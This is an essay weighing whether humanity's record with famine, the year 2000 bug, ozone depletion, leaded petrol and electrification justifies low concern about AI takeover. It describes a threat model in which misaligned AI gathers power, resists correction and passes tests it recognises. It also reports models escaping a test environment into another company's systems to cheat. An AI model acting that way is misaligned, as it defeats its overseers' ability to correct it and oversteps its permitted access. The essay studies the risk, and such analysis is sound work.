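# Does humanity's record of solving problems justify low concern about AI takeover?

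## The argument that past problem-solving makes AI takeover unlikely

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems irreversibly gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. People might survive a takeover but have no further say in their future. Many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Others consider it remote, and many of them cite history. They argue that most past fears of new technologies came to nothing, and that engineers and governments brought the real dangers under control. In what is called the argument from precedent, they infer from this record that people will probably manage the dangers of AI too.

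People who fear a takeover reason roughly as follows. AI companies want systems that can carry out long projects without supervision, because such systems could do the work of engineers, scientists and managers. These systems would have to pursue goals over long periods. Developers try to instil the goals they intend by training a system on vast amounts of data, rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, but the system may end up with different goals, in which case it is misaligned. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown or retraining, so a capable misaligned system would have reason to gather power, resist correction, and behave well for as long as people could still stop it. Competition pushes companies and countries to build such systems anyway, and to run enormous numbers of copies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking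 AI systems*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, sets out this argument and calls a takeover a "one-way transition", though it describes the case as "strong but not decisive".

### Four versions of the argument

The argument from precedent has at least four versions, which need different premises and fail in different places.

One concerns the alarms themselves. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, runs through the warnings of prominent AI researchers and answers, "We have heard this before." Set out in steps:

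1. People have often predicted that a new technology would bring catastrophe.
2. Those predictions have generally proved false.
3. The prediction of an AI takeover is of the same kind.
4. So it is probably false too.

Miron's evidence is weaker than it looks. Four of the six historical examples come from people who underestimated a technology: a computer executive who saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, an astronomer who called the internet overhyped, an economist who compared the internet's effects to those of the fax machine, and the Microsoft chief who said the iPhone had no chance. If their mistakes bear on AI at all, they count against dismissing it. The other two examples are alarms: the atomic scientists' warning in 1946 that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment.

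Rohit Krishnan, an essayist on technology, bases his argument on how people fix technology's faults rather than on the poor record of past predictions. "We make tech safe as we build it," Krishnan writes in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, and adds that otherwise nobody would use it. Nobody would drive even a very fast car if it sometimes blew up, or if it turned right when the driver steered left, so manufacturers have to remove such faults.

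1. Developers and users discover a technology's faults as they build and use it.
2. They have strong reasons to fix those faults, because people abandon products that harm them.
3. The faults that could lead to an AI takeover will also show themselves early, while the damage is small.
4. So people will fix them in time.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended it in a 2019 interview, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023). He said that AI systems will probably fail in survivable ways before they fail in unsurvivable ones, and that people will presumably learn from the early failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that no researcher knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system might fail. Their reply weakens Shah's premise without refuting it. Shah himself put the chance of things going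 well by default at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that they do not.

Another version of the argument relies on governments and regulators. In a July 2023 blog post excerpted by OODA Loop, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked what would happen if a future AI "wants to get rid of us". Gates's answer was "We've done it before". Kelly's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle* reports that the example was the car, whose arrival eventually led to seat belts. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel writing in RealClearWorld (2026), used the harder case of nuclear weapons. Buccino argues that the world responded to them with governance: a 1946 American law put atomic energy under civilian oversight, a regulatory commission followed in 1974, and treaties limited the spread of the weapons.

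1. Some earlier technologies were at least as dangerous as AI.
2. Laws, regulators and treaties kept their dangers within tolerable limits.
3. AI is no harder to govern than those technologies were.
4. So laws, regulators and treaties will keep the danger of an AI takeover within tolerable limits.

Buccino supports the third premise by asserting that AI "has no agency" and does not spontaneously develop goals. Nuclear history cannot establish this claim about AI, and a later incident casts doubt on part of it. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into another company's systems to cheat on the test. People had given the models their goal, which is consistent with Buccino's claim that AI does not develop goals spontaneously. But nobody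 had told the models to pursue it this way, which is awkward for the claim that AI has no agency.

Gates has since changed his view considerably. In August 2026 he warned of systems that people might struggle to control, as Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported, and complained that there was "no plan to ease the entry into the AI era". By December, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he called the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading", arguing that AI is the first technology able to think like a human. The letter still proposes seven steps for Congress, so he evidently still believes that institutions can act, but he no longer cites those precedents as the reason for confidence.

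The last version of the argument is about pace. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and expect it to spread "over decades, not years".

1. Powerful technologies have changed societies slowly, because people and organisations change their habits slowly.
2. The same limits apply to AI.
3. Decades are long enough for institutions to notice harm and adapt.
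4. So institutions will adapt before AI systems could take control.

This version of the argument could be sound even if every past alarm had been justified. However, it assumes that AI could take over only after being widely adopted, and a sceptic could doubt that this is true of a sufficiently capable system.

These versions of the argument sometimes conflict. Miron treats the nuclear warnings of 1946 as a false alarm, while Buccino treats nuclear weapons as an apocalyptic danger that governance contained. The same case cannot show both that there was nothing to fear and that people brought a real danger under control. If Buccino is right, the warnings were reasonable and may have helped to bring about the controls. If they did help, they were self-defeating predictions, meaning warnings that prove false because people act on them.

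### What "low concern" can mean

Someone who has "low concern" about AI takeover may believe that it is improbable, or that it calls for no measures beyond the testing, liability and regulation that apply to any new product. People easily move from the first belief to the second, but the second does not follow from the first.

Suppose the probability is 1%, which is about where one group of experienced forecasters ended up after discussion. There are roughly 8 billion people alive. If a takeover killed all of them, a 1% chance of it would equal, in expectation, 80 million deaths. A programme that removed only a tenth of the risk, bringing it from 1% to 0.9%, would be worth 8 million lives on the same reckoning. In general a precaution is worth its price when

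*r* × *p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's cost, in the same units as the loss. A small *p* does not settle the matter when *L* is enormous. To conclude that no special measures are needed, one must also hold that the available measures would not work, or that they cost too much, or that ordinary rules already do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer an argument of this sort. They hold that drastic restrictions, designed for a superintelligence, would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. That is an argument about *C*, and it needs its own evidence.

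A second problem with using a 1% estimate to justify inaction is that the forecaster may be assuming that companies and governments will keep working to prevent a takeover. Airline passengers face a very low risk of a crash partly because mechanics inspect the aircraft, so the low risk is not a reason to stop the inspections.

Several skeptics of AI catastrophe still want precautions. Buccino asks for mandatory testing of high-risk systems before federal agencies buy them, and for audits by independent researchers. An analysis from Brookings welcomed policymakers' shift in 2025 towards more urgent AI risks, but insisted that they also understand the threat to human existence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions need "serious reforms" and that resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm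 from any source, "must become central". They question the speed of AI's effects and the value of relying on alignment alone, but they do not recommend complacency.

### Base rates and reference classes

The argument from precedent relies on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Choosing the reference class is harder than counting how often the outcome occurred in it.

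If a family's kitchen smoke alarm has gone off forty times, each time because of burnt toast, the base rate of fire in that reference class is zero, and the family sensibly looks at the toaster when the alarm sounds again at breakfast. But if it then sounds at three in the morning with everyone in bed, it also belongs to a narrower class, alarms with nobody cooking, which has no earlier cases. The family can learn very little from the breakfast alarms, because burnt toast explains all of them and nobody is making toast now.

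Forty smoke alarms without a fire do not show that there is no risk of fire. If one alarm in fifty signalled a real fire, a run of forty false ones would still occur about 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). A clean record of moderate length rules out a high rate of disaster, but it is consistent with both a 2% rate and a rate of nearly zero. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is over differences of that size.

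AI belongs to many classes, and their track records differ. New technologies that frightened people have rarely led to catastrophe, but when one side in an encounter was far more capable than the other, the weaker side has often done badly. There are no completed cases yet of machines that exceed their makers at nearly all cognitive tasks. We cannot choose between these classes by counting cases. We need a reason to think that whatever produced the outcome in the old cases is also at work in the new one, a problem philosophers have studied under the name of analogy.

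### What makes an analogy strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A familiar case resembles a new case in certain respects and has some further feature, so the new case plausibly has that feature too. Good and bad arguments share this form, and counting resemblances does not separate them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this by noting that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

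Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the known similarities must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred in the new one. Second, the new case must not be known to lack any property that was essential to the result in the familiar case.

British courts have reasoned in a very similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, in part because the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. Although a crane is far more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger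 beer, the precedent depended on whether the victim could have inspected the object, and only the workman could have.

A defender of the argument from precedent can object that this standard is too demanding. The encyclopedia calls Hesse's causal condition arguably too strict, since people reason well from strong correlations whose causes they do not know. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals, and correctly guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. Perhaps a long run of mastered technologies deserves the same trust, even if nobody can say exactly why people mastered them. But Franklin treated the list as a reason to run a test, writing "Let the experiment be made." If the experiment had failed, Franklin would only have had to give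 up a hypothesis, whereas the equivalent test for AI would risk the takeover that people want to avoid.

More examples do not necessarily strengthen the argument. By the usual textbook guidelines, several independent analogies support a conclusion better than one does. But if a hundred technologies all became safe through the same process, and AI might disable that process, they amount to something closer to one analogy. Under the same guidelines, a modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one, so history better supports the claim that people will correct many faults in AI than the claim that they will correct every fault that could make them lose control.

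The main objection to the argument from precedent follows from Hesse's conditions. Past successes depended on overseers (the people and institutions that monitor a system and can correct or stop it) being able to see a failure, survive it and change something before the next one. An AI system able to outthink or outpace its overseers could remove those conditions, and they might then get only one critical try.

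Whether the objection holds depends on how people overcame earlier dangers. The correction may have come from a regulator, a market, an invention or luck, and luck gives no reason for confidence about future dangers. The speed of the correction relative to the harm also matters. Seat belts arrived decades after the car, but societies could survive the delay because crashes kill a few people at a time. A third consideration is whether the hazard responds to correction. A leaking roof does not react to repairs, bacteria evolve resistance to a drug without planning to, and a burglar studies the new lock. Krishnan's exploding car does not react to correction either, but those who fear a takeover expect advanced AI to look for ways around safeguards, as a burglar does.

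## Disasters that were predicted and did not happen: famine, the year 2000 bug and the ozone layer

Mass famine, the year 2000 computer bug and the loss of the ozone layer often appear together in lists of disasters that experts predicted but that did not happen. Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions would starve, but he was wrong, as plant breeders were already raising harvests. In the other two cases, programmers and atmospheric chemists had found real problems, and people acted on their warnings. Programmers repaired the faulty software before 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying ozone.

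### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in New Scientist in 1967 that vast famines would strike between 1970 and 1985. "Hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death," he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). He expanded the article into *The Population Bomb* (1968), which sold more than two million copies. The world's population was then growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and Ehrlich did not believe that harvests could keep up. His fear had some basis, since famine had killed roughly 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961.

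Famine deaths then fell more steeply than at any other time on record. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people each, reports about 130 million deaths in the century before 1970 and fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022. Average deaths fell from 1.3 million a year to under 200,000, while the population more than doubled. The number of new famines fell much less, from about five per decade to about four, so most of the decline came from fewer deaths in each famine.

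Better crops explain part of this. World wheat production rose from 222 million tonnes in 1961 to 808 million in 2022, according to *Advances in genome editing in plants within an evolving regulatory landscape*. That is an increase from about 72 to 100 kilograms per person. In India, the average wheat yield rose from 0.8 tonnes per hectare in the 1960s to about 3 in the 1990s. Farmers there used up water to achieve this. *Expected increase in staple crop imports in water-scarce countries in 2050* describes severe depletion in many places, with groundwater deteriorating across much of Haryana and Punjab.

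The breeding work began long before Ehrlich's warning. The American plant scientist Norman Borlaug developed hardier wheat in Mexico in the 1940s and 1950s, and by 1956 Mexico was growing enough to feed its people, according to the Nobel Prize website's profile *Norman Borlaug*. The head of the American aid agency coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in a speech on 8 March 1968, two days before the Washington Post reprinted Ehrlich's article. Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich helped to found, reports his defence that he meant his warnings to prevent famine and that nobody could have foreseen the jump in yields. The dates count against both claims, because Mexico's 1956 harvest came 12 years before Ehrlich's book, and some people had already seen the jump in yields by the time it was published.

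Yet Borlaug also worried about population growth. In *Acceptance Speech*, his Nobel Peace Prize address, Borlaug (1970) called the new wheat "a temporary success" and said there could be "no permanent progress" against hunger until those working on food and those working on population control worked together. So a general fear of hunger helped to prevent it, because it drove people like Borlaug to spend decades on wheat, but Ehrlich's particular forecast added little to that fear.

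Better crops were only part of the reason the predicted famines did not happen. Similar weather struck northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s, but it led to between 9 and 13 million deaths the first time and half a million the second. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) gives better transport, which let relief arrive promptly, as one important reason for the difference. Trade, rising incomes, health care, early-warning systems and the spread of democracy also helped. Thousands of people working independently each removed part of the danger, and if one of them failed, the others carried on.

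The famines that still kill large numbers of people mostly involve war or the abuse of political power. The people causing these famines can adapt to relief efforts. A besieging army, unlike a drought, may look for the villages that relief trucks have missed. Progress against famine has also reversed. Famines almost disappeared in the first decade of this century, but they caused more than a million deaths from 2020 to 2023, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

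The alarm about population also did harm. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials pressured or forced millions of people to be sterilised, with encouragement from foreign lenders who shared Ehrlich's fears. Anyone who argues for drastic precautions against a possible disaster has to take such harm into account.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Ehrlich also expected raw materials to run short, and in 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged him to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper on 29 September. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October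 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

People have cited the result ever since as proof that ingenuity overcomes scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the same bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) had already reported one explanation in a column, that an oil shock had just pushed the prices of energy-intensive goods to a peak in 1980. She also reported that the climate scientist James Hansen had won $100 from a sceptic by betting that one of the next three years would be the warmest on record.

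But the rerun is weaker evidence than it appears, because its 98 overlapping periods contain only about ten separate decades, and a single price boom decides many of the bets at once. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Simon wins five of the century's ten decades by large margins, and also wins a bet over the whole century. The choice of years can therefore favor either man.

Ehrlich replied that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that things are going well. The comparison is unfair because Simon had an explanation as well as a run of falling prices. When a material becomes expensive, people look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper wire with optical fibre. This explanation gave him a better basis for judging what would happen next than the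 price record alone.

Simon was selective about his measures too. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered to bet on 15 other trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forest and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused because he considered them indirect measures of human welfare. He would have lost 11 of the 15 bets.

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 67 meant 1967. Much of their code was still running in the 1990s. On 1 January 2000 it would read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate interest, ages, expiry dates and maintenance schedules. People worried most that systems in banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail on the same night.

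Common estimates put the worldwide cost of fixing the year 2000 bug at $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Programmers searched old code for dates and rewrote or replaced it. Then they tested their work by setting the clock on a spare machine to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watching what happened. An international centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress. Russian and American officers sat together at a base in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer glitch for a missile attack.

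The year 2000 bug caused some failures, but nothing close to a general breakdown anywhere. Thousands of British card terminals stopped working on 28 December 1999 because their software processed dates a few days ahead. The Pentagon briefly could not process data from some of its spy satellites, and monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome before staff found the error in May 2000.

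It is unclear whether the year 2000 repairs prevented a disaster. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States or Britain, and they came through about as well. The economist John Quiggin, who pressed this point in 2005, concluded that much of the money had been wasted and that organisations should have left many less critical systems alone and fixed whatever failed. Defenders of the repairs answer that the countries that spent little also depended less on computers, received corrected software from the same American and European suppliers, and could copy methods that others had already paid to develop. These answers are plausible, but nobody can check them properly, since no heavily computerised country left its systems unrepaired.

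Most likely, the year 2000 bug was a real fault, the repairs prevented a good deal of expensive trouble, and there was never much chance that civilisation would collapse. Quiggin's advice to fix systems once they fail suits payroll, where a wrong cheque can be corrected the next day, but it would have been poor advice for a missile-warning system.

The year 2000 bug is an unusually favourable precedent for AI. Programmers knew the date, the cause and the remedy years ahead, and a program with a date fault behaves the same way in a test as it will when the real date arrives. But a misaligned AI system that could recognise a test would have a reason to pass it.

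### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer of ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere over a period of years, and there ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

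Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end of the cycle and can repeat it, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland worked this out from laboratory chemistry. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, although nobody had yet measured any ozone loss and manufacturers disputed the theory.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Chemists had identified the cause correctly but greatly underestimated the damage. Their models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter, and so predicted a loss of several per cent over many decades. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as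 suspect.

Governments reacted fast. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund paid poorer countries' costs. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to profit from selling the substitutes.

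Our World in Data's *Data Insights* shows that the ozone hole grew rapidly through the 1980s and stopped growing in the late 1990s. In 2022, the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty's rules. Scientists can also detect violations. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again.

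Unlike with the year 2000 bug, researchers can estimate what would have happened to the ozone layer if no one had acted. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Precautions prevented that loss, so it is a mistake to treat the ozone layer as a false alarm and a reason to take fewer precautions.

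People deserve credit for correcting the damage to the ozone layer, but they were also lucky that the chemicals in use destroyed ozone slowly enough to leave time to act. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have built its products on bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone many times more effectively. Crutzen said its use would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify or measure the problem. He concluded that mankind had been "extremely lucky", since nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine would do to the atmosphere before 1974.

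### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who led the development of CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, had found in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", the premature ignition that wastes power and damages the engine. Ethanol also worked, but General Motors could not patent it. According to Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), that is why the company chose lead.

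Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to lead. The next year Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, argued that leaded petrol endangered the public. A government committee found no good grounds for banning it, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research into its safety. American regulators began to cut the lead content only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Hamilton's warning. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

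A warning about CFCs led to a treaty in 13 years, while a warning about lead took about half a century to produce any serious restriction. Hamilton's evidence was at least as strong as Molina and Rowland's, but lead gradually raised adults' blood pressure and damaged children's brains, and satellites could not photograph that harm. The companies selling lead also controlled much of the evidence.

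Leaded petrol is a problem for the claim that people make technology safe because nobody will use it otherwise. Motorists liked it because their engines ran smoothly, and the harm fell largely on other people, who couldn't stop it by refusing to buy the petrol. Market pressure is good at removing faults that annoy the customer. If an AI system does excellent work and its misalignment would appear only later and affect everyone, its maker is closer to the position of General Motors with leaded petrol than to that of a company whose cars explode.

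### The coffeepocalypse

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who doubts the danger, has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. The writer Daniel Jeffries has argued at length that AI will turn out to be harmless, just as coffee did after people thought it would ruin society. The blogger Scott Alexander named this the "coffeepocalypse" argument on Astral Codex Ten and tried to find a version that works.

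Alexander considers whether such an example might be an existence proof that alarms can be mistaken. It is, but hardly anybody claims to be certain that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the example refutes almost no one. He admits that his own side argues in the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but not that they are wrong about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

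Perhaps, then, the example is meant to remind the listener of many others, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander replies with a list of dangers that people took too lightly: tobacco, lead in petrol, global warming, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda, and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. Drawing a lesson from the panics would require showing that they outnumber the ignored dangers, and nobody has counted. He concedes that requiring such counts would rule out most ordinary arguments.

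Even an example drawn at random from all past alarms would provide only slight evidence about alarms in general. An example that an advocate went looking for provides almost none, because the advocate was bound to find one. The same is true of Alexander's own list.

Even coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. Kings feared that their subjects would plot in coffee houses, and Charles II of England tried to close them in 1675. Alexander notes that conspirators did meet in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The blogger algon33 makes a similar point about other alarms that people now laugh at. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. In algon33's view, those who raised the alarm often foresaw the change correctly but misjudged whether it would be worth it. However, the people who now judge it worthwhile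 grew up after the change. After an AI takeover, nobody would be in a position to make that judgment and act on it.

A long list of false alarms still seems as though it should count for something. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay by a writer worried about AI, grants that the inference from past failures is valid but calls it weak. The probabilities show where the weakness lies. Let *h* be the chance that experts sound an alarm when a danger is real, and *f* the chance that they sound one when it is not. On hearing an alarm, one should revise the odds of danger as follows:

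odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × *h*/*f*.

Suppose the chance of danger was 1% before experts raised an alarm, and *h*, the chance that they raise one when the danger is real, is 90%. If *f*, the chance that they raise one when there is no danger, is 10%, the alarm lifts the chance of danger to about 8%. If *f* is also 90%, the chance stays at 1%. A terrible record can make an alarm worthless as evidence, but an alarm lowers the chance of danger only if experts are less likely to raise one when the danger is real than when it is not. Someone who ignores the alarm still has to look at how AI systems work to decide what the chance was beforehand.

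Ben Landau-Taylor strengthens the sceptical case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* by offering a reason why *f* should be high. He argues that since the First World War the public has had an appetite for stories in which technology destroys civilisation. Careful thinkers describe something that could happen in principle, popularisers announce that it will happen soon, and after twenty or thirty years people lose interest. His examples are bombing from the air, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and, finally, AI. He also says that each prediction should be judged on its own merits, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

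He counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, then explains that wealthy countries in the 1970s made industry install filters and treatment plants, and that manufacturers replaced CFCs. These were real problems that people solved, partly because others had made a fuss about them. Including averted dangers in a list of false alarms makes *f* look higher than it is.

### Sleepwalking

In a 2016 essay, the philosopher Stefan Schubert described the matching error among pessimists, which he called "sleepwalk bias". He argued that people who predict disasters often assume that everyone else will sleepwalk into them. Marx did not expect the ruling classes to make concessions to avoid revolution, and forecasters of environmental ruin did not expect substitutes and regulations. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will react to it. Another is that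 speakers blur the difference between a prediction ("this will happen") and a warning ("this will happen unless we act"). A flat prediction frightens people more than a conditional warning does, so a speaker who wants action has a motive to make one, even though it will prove false if people act and prevent the disaster.

If Schubert is right, people who fear an AI takeover may be too pessimistic, because they may underrate how hard people will work to prevent it. He raised this possibility himself, but said that researchers who study such risks may have thought about the bias enough to correct for it. The argument that people underrate these efforts is probably the best historical argument for low concern. It does not require past dangers to have been imaginary, and it fits the ozone layer and the year 2000 bug very well.

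The idea that we tend to underrate how people will respond to a danger fits leaded petrol badly, because the whole world failed to act for fifty years despite an expert's warnings. How far to adjust for this bias depends on whether people will notice the danger, agree about it, and have both a remedy and the time to use it.

As with aircraft inspections, a low risk that depends on people's vigilance is no reason for them to relax. Let *q* be the chance that people mount a serious response. Suppose that a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if they do not and a 2% chance if they do. The overall chance is then

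0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.02 × *q*.

With *q* at 90% this comes to about 7%. If enough people find that figure reassuring and stop trying, and *q* drops to 50%, it rises to 26%. The forecast of safety would then have defeated itself, just as a forecast of disaster can. An observer on another planet could simply lower the estimate to correct for sleepwalk bias, but people whose own effort is part of *q* also need to consider how the lower estimate affects that effort.

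### Which class does AI belong to?

The record of past alarms depends on which alarms one counts. Landau-Taylor lists half a dozen or more predictions that technology would soon end civilisation. None came true, but nobody could have kept the list if one had.

In a passage included in *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo considers only doomsday warnings that a large share of the relevant experts supported. He finds four: mass starvation from overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He judges the first false and the other three real threats that global effort wholly or partly averted. By that count, an expert-backed warning is more likely to be right than wrong. But Petillo says he was working from memory, and four cases are a very small sample, chosen by someone with a view about AI. The count also doesn't separate real dangers from threats to human survival. Losing the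 ozone layer would have been terrible, but it is far from clear that it would have ended humanity.

Still, sorting past fears by expert support is sensible, and it removes most of the comic examples. Victorian doctors did speculate that railway travel drove passengers mad, but they did not predict the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and explained in detail why it could not happen. Experts have not dismissed the fear of AI in the same way. Some of the field's most cited researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, share it, while others, such as Yann LeCun, reject it. The closest match is perhaps the fear about CFCs in 1974, when chemists had a mechanism but had observed no damage, and a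 reasonable person could have doubted them. By 1985 scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer, and there is no comparable evidence for AI takeover.

A sceptic may prefer to consider only past alarms about AI. False alarms of this kind justify some distrust of companies' warnings about their latest products, but they are poor evidence about takeover. In 2019, for example, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without any disaster, but hardly anyone had expected GPT-2 to take over. Hinton's 2023 forecast that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years cannot fail before 2043.

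Each of these classes gives a different number, so the choice between them has to depend on why the old cases turned out as they did. Many separate efforts reduced famine, so no single failure was decisive. The year 2000 bug had a known date and a known remedy. Ozone depletion had an early theory, visible damage and a few manufacturers with substitutes to sell. Lead was profitable and its damage was not visible, and it took decades longer to address. AI has an early theory, as ozone did, and large profits, as lead did, but no agreed date or remedy. All four of the old hazards also either developed slowly or came on a known date. CFCs took years to reach the stratosphere, and lead poisoned people for half a century while its dangers were debated, so people who responded late could still act.

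## Electricity: whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

American factories took about 45 years to switch from steam to electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. Whether this is reassuring about a takeover depends on which steps made electrification slow and whether AI systems would have to go through the same steps before they could do great harm.

### From steam engines to electric motors

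A nineteenth-century factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this arrangement determined the layout of the building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

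Manufacturers probably began to drive machines with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison first sold electric power. At first, most replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so that one department could stop while the others worked. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of producing goods, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

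The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, they could also build lighter roofs and run cranes anywhere in the plant. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system.

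Manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get these gains, and it rarely paid to scrap an old factory that still worked. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its old line shafts with electric motors in 1962. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

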